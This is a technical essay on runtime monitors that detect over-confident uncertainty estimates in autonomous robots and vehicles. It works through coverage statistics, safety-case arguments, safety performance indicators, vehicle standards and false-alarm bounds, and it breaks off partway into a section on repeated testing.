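# Runtime Detection of Over-Confident Predictions as Evidence in Safety Cases

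## Over-confident predictions, safety cases and runtime monitors

Autonomous systems act on predictions, such as a warehouse robot's estimate of its position or a driverless car's forecast of where a pedestrian will walk. Many of these predictions come from probabilistic predictors, which output a probability distribution, or an interval with a stated probability, instead of a single value. The planner (the software that chooses the next movement) sets its safety margin from the stated uncertainty, so a predictor that understates its uncertainty leaves the system with too little margin even when its best guesses are good. A component called a runtime monitor can check for this during operation by comparing the stated uncertainty with what then happens. A developer who runs such a monitor may want to cite it in the system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough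 for a given use.

### A robot near an edge

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses the example of a robot driving near a cliff to introduce the problem. If the robot reports only that the edge is 1.5 m away, its planner has no indication of how reliable that figure is. If the robot also reports a standard deviation, the planner can keep a greater distance from the edge when the standard deviation is large.

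Suppose that the robot reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m while its real errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and that these errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A central 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, so the robot's intervals extend 0.49 m. Relative to the real errors, 0.49 m is only 1.23 standard deviations. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of true positions inside the intervals is

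2Φ(1.645 × 0.3/0.4) − 1 ≈ 0.78.

The robot's 90% intervals therefore contain about 78% of outcomes, a share called the predictor's coverage at the 90% level. A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contain half. It is over-confident when its coverage is below the stated probability. The robot is over-confident at every level; for example, its 50% intervals contain only 39% of outcomes.

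The shortfall matters most to the planner when the safety target is strict. Suppose the planner lets the robot approach until the computed probability that it is already past the edge reaches some limit. The table gives the margin the planner keeps, the actual risk at that margin, and the margin it should have kept.

| Limit on the risk of being past the edge | Margin kept (0.3 m stated) | Real risk | Margin needed (0.4 m real) |
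|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.49 m | 1 in 9 | 0.66 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93 m | 1 in 98 | 1.24 m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.43 m | 1 in 5,500 | 1.90 m |

The same understatement roughly doubles the risk in the first row and multiplies it by about 180 in the last. Published planners respond to stated uncertainty in the same way. In *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mohamed, Ali and Liu, 2025), cutting the stated variance of an obstacle's position tenfold was enough to halve the distance that the planner required, from 1.72 m to 0.86 m.

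Coverage records only whether each interval contained the outcome. The probability integral transform (PIT) keeps more information. It is the probability the predictor assigned to values no larger than the one observed. If the robot predicts 1.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the true distance is 1.2 m, the PIT is 0.16. Over many predictions, a calibrated predictor yields PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot's values pile up at both ends, giving a U-shaped histogram, and 22% of them lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, where 10% should. Valentin also describes the other shapes, in which a hump in the middle indicates intervals that are too wide and a slope indicates bias, a tendency to err in one direction. Bias can also lower coverage. If the robot's errors did have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, but it always overestimated its distance from the edge by 0.3 m, its 90% intervals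 would contain only about 74% of outcomes.

An average over all predictions can hide over-confidence. Suppose the robot spends three-fifths of its time on a well-lit floor and the rest near the edge. The standard deviation of the prediction errors is 0.2 m on the well-lit floor and 0.4 m near the edge, but the predictor gives it as 0.3 m everywhere. Its 90% intervals then contain 99% of outcomes on the well-lit floor and 78% near the edge, which averages out at about 90%. The predictor therefore passes an overall check even though it is over-confident near the edge, where the robot could fall.

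### Why accuracy does not reveal over-confidence

Two robots can have the same real errors, averaging about 0.32 m, while one reports an uncertainty of 0.3 m and the other 0.4 m. Any score that compares only the best guess with the outcome ranks them equal, although only one is calibrated.

Researchers who build trajectory predictors have nonetheless relied mostly on such scores, as Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) point out. Their paper, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, measures the coverage of several neural networks that forecast where pedestrians will walk. On ETH, a set of recorded pedestrian tracks, a well-known network called Social-LSTM predicted regions that should have contained 86% of true positions but contained about 67%, and regions that should have contained 99% but contained about 82%. The small central regions, meant to contain 39%, contained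 slightly more than that. This predictor was therefore over-confident in its outer regions, which a planner with a strict risk limit depends on.

They then trained two versions of each network, one with the usual objective and one with an objective that rewards calibration, and connected both to a planner. For the network DSTIGCN on the ETH data, the usual version was much more accurate, with an average error of 1.14 m against 3.25 m. But it was worse calibrated, and the robot that used it collided with a pedestrian in 20% of 44 scenarios, against 9% for the other version. Only a few collisions separate those two figures, and the results elsewhere are mixed. On HOTEL, another set of tracks, three of the four networks led to more collisions in their better-calibrated version. The calibration score also treats too-wide and too-narrow regions alike, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean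 less over-confidence. The experiment establishes that accuracy is a poor guide to how safely a planner will behave, but it doesn't establish that any gain in calibration makes the robot safer.

### Too narrow and too wide

Whether a robot overestimates or underestimates its uncertainty matters for safety. If the real spread of its errors is 0.4 m, a robot that estimates 0.6 m stays further from the edge than necessary, so it takes longer routes and may refuse a passage it could have used. A robot that estimates 0.3 m goes too close to the edge.

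Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, measured the effects of over-confidence and under-confidence in simulation. Their robot drove 36 m along a corridor among pedestrians, with its stated uncertainties deliberately set too small or too large. In the most crowded corridor, they changed the pedestrian forecasts from too narrow to too wide while keeping the robot over-confident about its own position. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 88% to 95%, and the average journey lengthened from 47 to 57 seconds. With the narrow forecasts, the planner computed an average collision risk of 0.09%, yet the robot was within contact distance of a pedestrian in 4.8% of time steps. The wide forecasts reduced this only to 4.1% but raised the computed risk to 1.6%, so they mainly made the risk figure less misleading.

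One of their results is an exception to the rule that wider uncertainty is safer. When they inflated the uncertainty in the robot's position as well as in the pedestrian forecasts, the share of successful runs fell from 95% to 67%, the robot sped up, and the computed risk halved. They attribute this to probability dilution, in which the planner spreads probability over so many possible positions that little remains at any one of them.

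Valentin, by contrast, recommends inflating the stated variance whenever a check finds over-confidence and calls this "always directionally correct" in a safety-critical setting. That is right for the robot at the edge, because a wider distribution always places more probability past the edge as long as the robot's estimate puts it on the safe side. But for a small obstacle such as a pedestrian, if the uncertainty is the same in all directions, the computed probability of a collision rises with the standard deviation only until the standard deviation reaches about 0.7 times the distance to the obstacle, and then it falls. Intervals that are too wide usually hurt only performance, not safety, but a developer has to verify this for the planner in question.

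### Safety cases and runtime assurance

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British firm Adelard, define the basic parts of a safety case in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is factual material that supports a claim, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim that the developer asserts as true without justification. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly.

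For the robot, the top claim might be that its chance of being past the edge at its closest approach is at most 1 in 1,000. Two sub-claims could support it:

- the planner never lets the estimated distance fall below 3.09 stated standard deviations;
- the stated standard deviation is never smaller than the real one.

The argument is the calculation behind the second row of the table, which also relies on the assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution. Tests of the planner's code could provide evidence for the first sub-claim. For the second, the developer might drive the robot over a surveyed floor, record a few thousand estimates and true positions, and compute the coverage. All this evidence is collected before deployment, so applying it to operation requires assuming that the floor, the wheels and the sensors stay as they were in the tests. Worn tyres or a wet floor could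 raise the real errors from 0.3 m to 0.4 m while the stated figure stays the same. Such a change in calibration during operation is called calibration drift.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules build on a safety-case approach and require manufacturers to monitor vehicles continuously in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the relevant authority reviews the safety case.

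Runtime assurance protects a system during operation. It needs a monitor, which watches the system for signs of danger; a switch, which takes control from the normal planner when the monitor raises an alarm; and a fallback, the action that follows. The robot's fallback might be to stop, back away from the edge, or go on with a doubled margin. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) stress that detection is of little use without a recovery action, and that a monitor should be simple so that engineers can make it highly reliable. Their example is an industrial robot whose monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle.

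Ferreira and his co-authors observe that traditional monitors of this type often assume the system's estimate of its own situation is correct. A monitor that stops the robot when the estimated distance to the edge drops below 0.93 m uses the same over-confident estimate as the planner, so the two will fail together. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, also criticizes runtime monitors because they typically report only whether the system violated a constraint. They don't quantify the probability of failure, which is what the robot's top claim is about.

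### Three monitors that are easy to confuse

Engineers use the word "monitor" for at least three different checks on a predictor, and a safety case is unsound if it cites one as though it were another.

An unfamiliar-input monitor checks whether the current input resembles the predictor's training data. One common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar images well, so the monitor flags an image as unfamiliar when the copy differs greatly from the original. The survey's example is a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose vision system has no category for dogs.

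A wrong-prediction monitor checks whether the prediction the system is about to use is wrong. It may reject outputs with a low confidence score, or run the network many times with random parts switched off and reject the prediction if the answers vary too much. Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should judge monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, since some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. They also warn that neural networks' raw confidence scores tend to be too high.

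A calibration monitor, the subject here, checks whether stated uncertainty matches outcomes over many predictions. A single error can't show whether a robot is calibrated. A position error of 0.5 m lies outside the robot's 90% interval, but even a calibrated robot's errors fall outside its 90% interval one time in ten. The evidence comes from counting how many true positions fall inside the intervals. If the predictions are independent, a calibrated robot has about 90 of 100 inside, give or take 3. The over-confident robot has about 78. After 10 predictions the two are hard to tell apart, because a calibrated robot has 8 or fewer inside about a quarter of the time. Valentin builds a calibration monitor from e-values, measures of evidence that an engineer can check after every prediction without inflating the false-alarm rate. Valentin tests it on a simulated robot whose motion drifts in a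 way that its position filter does not model.

The three monitors can disagree. Fresh paint on the warehouse floor may trigger the unfamiliar-input monitor while the position estimates remain as good as before. Worn tyres leave the camera images unchanged and may produce no single error large enough to look wrong. Coverage still falls to 78%, and only the calibration monitor can detect this. But if the robot misjudges its position by 2 m once, beside the edge, the calibration monitor records one more miss among many, and only after the error has occurred. It also needs the robot's true position, for instance from a marker on the floor, before it can count anything.

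In the robot's safety case, the calibration monitor is relevant to the sub-claim that the stated standard deviation is not too small, and to the assumption that conditions still match those in the tests. A developer might cite the monitor to support the strong claim that the stated 0.3 m is currently adequate. A weaker claim is that if 0.3 m stops being adequate, the robot will stop before the accumulated risk near the edge grows too large. An even weaker claim is that the monitor's alarms are rarely false. Which claims may a safety case make because such a monitor is running?

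## Analysis of safety arguments: what claim a monitor can support

Before collecting any data, an engineer can examine a safety argument by writing out its claims and looking for ways the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound. For the robot near the edge, this analysis shows which claims a calibration monitor is relevant to and what evidence each claim needs, but it can't establish that any of the claims is true.

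### An example argument

Suppose the planner's limit is 1 in 1,000,000, so that it keeps the robot 1.43 m from the edge. The developer claims that in 10,000 approaches the robot will go over the edge at most 0.1 times on average. If the predictions stay calibrated, the expected number of falls is 0.01, which leaves 0.09 for periods of over-confidence. The safety case must then claim that if the robot becomes over-confident, it stops approaching the edge before these periods add 0.09 to the expected number of falls. Four claims support this one.

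| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Detection: the monitor raises an alarm when over-confidence becomes unsafe | Trials with mismatches of known size, of the types that the developer expects in operation |
| Timing: the alarm comes before the allowance runs out | The spread of detection delays, counted in approaches, for each size of mismatch |
| Fallback: after the alarm, the robot reaches a state in which its over-confidence no longer endangers it | Tests of the fallback that start with the robot already over-confident |
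| False alarms: unneeded alarms are rare enough, and harmless enough, to tolerate | A limit on the false-alarm rate, and a hazard analysis of the fallback itself |

The timing claim depends heavily on how large the mismatch is. The next table assumes that the robot goes on stating 0.3 m.

| Real standard deviation | Coverage of the 90% intervals | Risk per approach | Approaches before the allowance runs out |
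|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 m | 87% | 1 in 130,000 | more than 10,000 |
| 0.4 m | 78% | 1 in 5,500 | about 500 |
| 0.6 m | 59% | 1 in 115 | about 10 |

A drift to 0.33 m needs no alarm. A drift to 0.4 m leaves time for 500 comparisons if the robot learns its true position on every approach, but only 50 if it passes a floor marker on every tenth approach. A drift to 0.6 m is much easier to detect, but with markers that sparse the robot gets only about one comparison before the allowance runs out. The claim that a monitor "detects over-confidence in time" can therefore be tested only if it states which sizes of mismatch it covers and how often the robot learns its true position.

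The fallback can also be effective only within a limited range. If the robot doubles its margin after an alarm, the risk returns to 1 in 1,000,000 only when the real standard deviation is 0.6 m or less. Stopping has no such limit, provided the robot is still on the safe side when it stops.

A developer might want to make the stronger claim that the stated 0.3 m is adequate right now because the monitor is silent. Silence is good evidence for this only if the monitor would probably have raised an alarm if 0.3 m were inadequate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tyres have worn enough to matter. If the monitor detects such wear nine times in ten, its silence lowers that chance to about 1%. If it detects the wear one time in five, its silence lowers it only to about 8%.

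The monitor doesn't check whether the map shows the edge in the right place, whether the planner's code keeps the margin, or whether the brakes work, so it can't support those claims in the safety case. It also does little to test the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution even far from the centre. The 1.43 m depends on that assumption, so the safety case needs other evidence about rare, large errors. Suppose that one error in 1,000 comes from a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 m, perhaps because the robot briefly mistakes one shelf for another. The coverage of the 90% intervals would drop only to 89.95%, and the robot would need more than 300,000 comparisons before that drop was as large as the ordinary chance variation in its count. Yet the risk per approach would rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 13,000, nearly eight times what the developer claimed.

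### Deriving the monitor from the argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose deriving monitors from the safety case, whereas engineers often choose what to monitor by judgement or by what data are available. For each element of the safety argument, the engineer writes down what could happen in operation to defeat it. They call this statement a challenge claim, and the observation that would make it true counter-evidence. For each item of counter-evidence, the engineer then defines what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the value that acts as the trigger.

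Their example is a self-driving car's object detector. The safety case claims that the detector meets its safety requirement, and the challenge is that it does not do so on the road. The monitor counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the whole fleet, and the trigger is a rate 10% higher than in the pre-deployment tests. Because the test results comfortably exceeded the requirement, the fleet reaches this trigger while it still meets the requirement. Another trigger in their table is closer to calibration drift. It occurs when the camera's measurements drift faster than the designers assumed.

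After a trigger, the responsible organisation first carries out an impact assessment to work out which branches of the argument the counter-evidence affects. It may be able to rebut the challenge, for instance by showing that a second sensor makes up for the shortfall. Otherwise it has to lower the speed limit, keep the cars out of certain conditions or, in the extreme case, ground the fleet.

The same procedure works for the robot. The second sub-claim in its safety case is that the stated standard deviation is never smaller than the real one, and the evidence is a test on a surveyed floor. The challenge is that coverage is lower in operation than on that floor, and the counter-evidence is a count of misses at the markers. The trigger follows from the allowance. A real standard deviation of about 0.334 m would use up the allowance over 10,000 approaches, which corresponds to a miss rate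 of 14% instead of the 10% in the test. A trigger copied from the car, one-tenth above the test rate, would fire at 11% misses, which is still tolerable.

But such a threshold does not account for chance. In 100 comparisons, a perfectly calibrated robot has more than 11 misses about 30% of the time. The gap between 10% and 11% would reach three standard errors only after roughly 8,000 comparisons, and a drift to 0.4 m allows only 500. From the analysis of the argument, the developer can learn which quantity to monitor and how large a shortfall matters, but must still work out the statistical design. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also left the evaluation of their method in operation to later work, and the method covers only the challenges that its users think of.

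Bloomfield and colleagues begin with the architecture in their monitor template, part of a set that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes as influential. The template divides the claim that a monitored subsystem is safe among three parts. The sensor, which contains the machine learning, has some stated level of performance. The guard detects when the system is about to leave its permitted operating region, and the recovery function brings it back. A side claim must then justify that these three properties together make the subsystem safe, and the template places most of the reasoning there. A developer can have good evidence for each part and still lack this justification, for example if the guard needs two seconds and the recovery function assumes that it has three.

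The guards come in three types, which monitor the environment, the internal state of the learned component, or its behaviour. A calibration monitor is closest to a behaviour guard because it evaluates outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a behaviour guard can fully check the outputs of a learned component, since small changes in the input may change the output a great deal. They do expect it to reveal slower problems, such as skewed training data or a model that no longer fits its surroundings, and calibration drift is a problem of this type.

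They also list defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, which they collected at workshops with safety specialists. Several apply to the robot. The guard may take too long to run its checks, and its confidence measure may not have been validated. The guard and the sensor may depend on the same input, so that one fault disables both. A guard that is too sensitive may cause unsafe behaviour in the wider system, and one that is not sensitive enough may allow it. For these last two, they recommend analysing the trade-off between false and missed alarms at the system level, which is why the example argument has a separate claim about false alarms.

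### Safety performance indicators

UL's standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), gives measurements from operation a formal place in the safety case. It covers how to build and evaluate safety arguments for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL released the third edition on 17 March 2023, and it was still the most recent in June 2026.

ANSI/UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, define an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The SPI supports the claim until the measurement crosses the threshold, at which point the claim is false and someone has to repair the argument. A count of missed detections is not an SPI until the developer has specified how many misses the rest of the system can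 tolerate. Smoothness in corners is usually not an SPI either, because it may have little to do with crashes.

UL 4600 distinguishes leading indicators, which give warning before a loss, from lagging ones, which count past losses and incidents. According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, the standard does not allow relying on lagging indicators alone. For the robot, the number of times it has crossed the edge is a lagging indicator, while its coverage at the floor markers is a leading one because most misses happen where the robot can't fall.

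Ratiu and colleagues stress that a violated SPI means the claim is false, but a claim can be false even when its SPI is satisfied. For example, the robot that occasionally mistakes one shelf for another has a coverage of 89.95% but a risk far above the limit. They also point out that a leading indicator may not leave enough time to respond. To address these problems, they propose monitoring the SPIs themselves. If system-level losses occur without a warning from any lower-level SPI, the set of SPIs is inadequate. One robot going over the edge while its coverage SPI was satisfied would be enough to show this, but only after the loss had occurred.

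An alarm from a statistical monitor may be due to chance, so it does not strictly falsify the claim that the stated uncertainty is adequate. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's impact assessment allows for this, since they accept that a badly defined trigger can produce a false positive. A developer who attaches a calibration monitor to a claim as an SPI should therefore state the monitor's false-alarm probability. E-values provide a proven upper limit on that probability. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) takes a more gradual approach and updates the confidence in an argument during operation.

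An SPI also differs from an onboard monitor in that the developer, rather than the vehicle, acts on it. Koopman and Kane note that a single vehicle often can't do anything about a violation, and that some violations show up only in the history of a fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, one incident by itself is little evidence that the rate is too high. Pooling data across a fleet also helps to check calibration. A hundred robots with 100 comparisons each yield 10,000 comparisons, enough to distinguish a miss rate of 11% from one of 10%. But if one robot has worn tyres and its coverage falls from 90% to 78%, the fleet's average falls by only 0.12 percentage points, well within chance variation. The developer needs the pooled count to detect changes that affect every robot, such as a faulty software update, and separate counts to detect changes that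 affect only one.

Calibration can matter even to SPIs that don't mention it. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) considers a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the car misses a pedestrian, but the car can't measure this directly while driving. The specialists who build the detector may propose a substitute, such as the disagreement among several neural networks. If that substitute understates the uncertainty, the SPI will stay satisfied while detection gets worse. A calibration monitor could then supply evidence for the SPI, if the developer can find out later which pedestrians the car missed.

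### Standards and regulations

None of the main standards sets a numerical requirement for calibration monitors, and the figures they contain are poorly suited to them. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, rates a safety mechanism by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a hardware element's failure rate that the mechanism detects or controls. This is unrelated to the coverage of prediction intervals. The 2018 edition has three classes: low at 60%, medium at 90% and high at 99%.

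To place a calibration monitor in one of these classes, a developer would need to know how often each size of mismatch occurs. For example, a monitor might detect 99% of drifts to 0.6 m and 50% of drifts to 0.4 m. If nine out of ten drifts are to 0.6 m, it detects 94% overall and reaches the medium class. If nine out of ten are to 0.4 m, it detects 55% and doesn't reach even the low class. Engineers have failure rates for resistors and memory chips, but they rarely have comparable figures for wet floors or changes in pedestrians' behaviour. A sensitivity sweep, which reports detection separately for each size of mismatch, is therefore less misleading than a single percentage.

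ISO 26262 also requires detection and reaction together to fit within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. For a failed steering sensor, the interval might be a fraction of a second. Over-confidence has no natural interval of this type, because the robot could go over the edge on its first approach after the tyres wear out. A strict reading would therefore allow less than one approach, which rules out any monitor that needs dozens of comparisons. The 500 approaches in the example are based instead on a limit on accumulated risk, and the developer has to defend that choice openly in the safety case.

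ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, includes provisions on assurance arguments and on measures during operation. A car's developer would naturally document a calibration monitor under it, but would have to justify the choice of monitor and threshold. In aviation, the 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 describes runtime assurance for aircraft with complex functions that engineers can't fully verify. A calibration monitor fits this scheme only partly, because it can trigger the fallback when the predictor deteriorates gradually, but a faster mechanism has to protect the aircraft from a single bad prediction.

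When the United Nations forum discussed its rules for driverless vehicles in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (session record, GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers must also submit their safety management to audits and report how their vehicles perform after deployment (UN News, 2026). A manufacturer could use a calibration monitor as part of that in-service monitoring, but it would have to defend the monitor's threshold to the authority.

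A summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the starting date as January 2027, whereas ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. January is more plausible for the binding regulation, because governments normally have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation. If January is correct, no manufacturer has yet had to defend a safety case under the regulation.

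### How much a monitor can lower the probability of failure

Some safety cases need to quantify the benefit of a second line of protection. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives a number for this benefit in systems such as the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. Channel A is complex (the plant's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code), so its engineers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail however long it operates.

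Let pA be the probability that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular occasion. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

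P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels that both merely fail rarely would be wrong, because situations that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Their failures are therefore correlated, and the assessor would have to know how strongly.

In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may share a cause. If the engineers misunderstood what the system has to do, both channels could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubt into a separate probability C and assume that the system certainly fails if the doubt is justified. With PA and PB for the assessor's own probabilities, the bound becomes

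P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB.

Their illustrative values are 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, which gives 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C. If the engineers made PB a hundred times smaller, the total would fall only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Rushby then adapt the bound to a system in which a main channel performs all the functions and a monitor can only raise an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is at most M1 + FA × PB1, where M1 is the rate of failures due to anything the two share, such as a sensor, FA is the failure rate of the main channel, and PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures.

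A calibration monitor is not perfect in the sense this formula requires. Its code can be short enough to verify, but even a faultless implementation misses some over-confidence because it draws conclusions from a limited number of comparisons. If perfection means raising an alarm in time whenever the robot is dangerously over-confident, the monitor is certainly imperfect, so PB is 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without the monitor. The developer could define perfection more narrowly, as raising an alarm whenever the statistic crosses its threshold. PB may then be very small, but the bound would cover only failures to raise that alarm. Littlewood and Rushby anticipate this difficulty, writing that how well a monitored property tracks the real event is a matter of "reliability, not perfection".

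A modified bound can keep the two ways of failing apart. Let PA be the probability that dangerous over-confidence begins on a given day, PB the probability that the monitor's implementation is faulty, and m the probability that a faultless monitor fails to raise the alarm in time. Adding the two routes gives

P(dangerous over-confidence without a timely alarm) ≤ C + PA × (PB + m).

With the illustrative values above and m = 0.1, the result is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, six times the original figure. Making PB a hundred times smaller would reduce it only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. When a monitor misses one case in ten, further proof that its code is correct adds almost nothing, and the developer would gain more by measuring and reducing m. The developer also has to measure m on days when over-confidence actually begins. If a wet floor both increases the position errors and hides the markers, dry-floor trials give a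 value that is far too low.

Shared sensors raise C. Suppose the robot uses one camera both to estimate its position and to read the floor markers that provide its true position. If a knock tilts the camera, the estimate and the marker reading may shift by the same amount, so the errors cancel and coverage looks normal. If this happened on one day in 10,000, C would be at least 10⁻⁴ however good the statistics were. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) recommends that developers never assume independent failures and estimate the correlation from experiments where possible. For the robot, this could mean checking some of its positions with a laser tracker on the warehouse wall.

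Unneeded alarms can also do harm. Littlewood and Rushby bound them separately by M2 + FB2 × PB2, where M2 again stands for shared mechanisms, PB2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, and FB2 is its rate of unneeded alarms if it is. They then weight missed failures and unneeded alarms by the harm each causes and add them. For a calibration monitor, the bound on unneeded alarms also needs an extra term, because even a faultless monitor raises some false alarms by chance.

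Two incidents show how much harm a monitor can do. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics even though the roll rates were real, and the main flight displays went blank for a while. The monitor had done what its specification required, so proving that its code met the specification would not have helped.

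The second incident involved the opposite choice. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. An independent component could detect low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This property would come directly from the safety case, and monitoring it would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

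An unneeded stop well back from the edge delays the warehouse robot by a few minutes, so its developer can use a sensitive monitor. For a car, the harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Slowing down a little is usually harmless, but stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than the over-confidence the monitor is meant to detect.

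## Mathematical proof: the limit on false alarms

Before the robot drives, its developer can prove a limit on how often the monitor will raise false alarms. The proof applies to a monitor that counts outcomes falling outside the stated intervals, and it depends on a condition that real predictors can violate.

### A check before release

The simplest calibration check uses a fixed set of comparisons made before deployment. If a predictor is calibrated and the comparisons are independent, the number of outcomes inside its 90% intervals follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The test rejects the predictor if a calibrated one would produce a count that extreme less than 5% of the time.

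A two-sided test rejects a robot that has too few misses as well as one that has too many. For safety-critical systems, Valentin recommends rejecting only for too many misses, since too few means that the intervals are too wide. In 100 comparisons, a calibrated robot has 15 or more misses 7% of the time and 16 or more 4% of the time, so the one-sided test rejects at 16. The over-confident robot, whose real standard deviation is 0.4 m, has 22 misses on average, and the test rejects it about 94% of the time.

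With very large samples, the test also rejects harmless deviations. Chance variation in the share of misses shrinks as the sample grows, but a real shortfall in coverage does not, so even a tiny shortfall eventually becomes detectable. In the example argument, a robot with a real standard deviation of 0.33 m needs no alarm, but it misses 13.5% of the time instead of 10%, and with 1,000 comparisons the test rejects it about 95% of the time. The same problem occurs in medical research, where *Development of an Asthma Exacerbation Risk Prediction Model for Conversational Use* cautions that very small deviations can become statistically significant in large samples.

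Valentin solves this by testing against the lowest acceptable coverage instead of the stated one. The difference is the tolerance, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points. The robot's tolerance is 4 points, because a rise in the miss rate from the stated 10% to 14% would use up the safety argument's entire allowance for falls.

| Comparisons | Misses needed to reject, no tolerance | Misses needed to reject, 4-point tolerance | Average misses at 0.33 m | Average misses at 0.4 m |
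|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 21 | 13 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 159 | 135 | 217 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the test with the tolerance accepts the harmless robot at least 98% of the time and almost always rejects the dangerous one. With only 100 comparisons, adding the tolerance lowers the chance of rejecting the dangerous robot from 94% to about 61%.

A developer may also want to check several intervals, such as the 50%, 90% and 99% intervals. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give a calibrated predictor a 40% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) keeps that chance to at most 5%, but it is stricter than necessary because every test uses the same outcomes.

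Valentin prefers a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It starts from the PIT value U of each outcome and folds it around the middle:

V = |2U − 1|.

V is 0 if the outcome is at the median of the prediction and close to 1 if it is far into either tail. An outcome lies inside the central 90% interval exactly when V is at most 0.9, so the distribution of V gives the coverage at every level at once. The one-sided test finds the level where coverage falls furthest below its nominal value and rejects if the shortfall exceeds √(ln(1/α)/2N), where α is the accepted probability of a false rejection and N is the number of comparisons. For α = 5% and N = 100, the limit is 12.2 percentage points. The over-confident robot's largest shortfall is about 14 points, at the 75% level.

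This test is weak at the outer levels, which matter most to a planner with a strict risk limit. At the 99% level, the same robot falls short by only about 4 percentage points, although it misses five times as often as it should.

To find over-confidence that an average hides, Valentin suggests sorting the predictions by their stated uncertainty and testing each group separately. That wouldn't help with the robot that states 0.3 m everywhere, so its developer would have to sort by location instead.

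### Why repeating the test fails

If the developer repeats the check every day during operation, testing at the 5% level each time, it will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year even if calibration never changes (Farran, 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*). If each test uses only that day's data, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, after two weeks.

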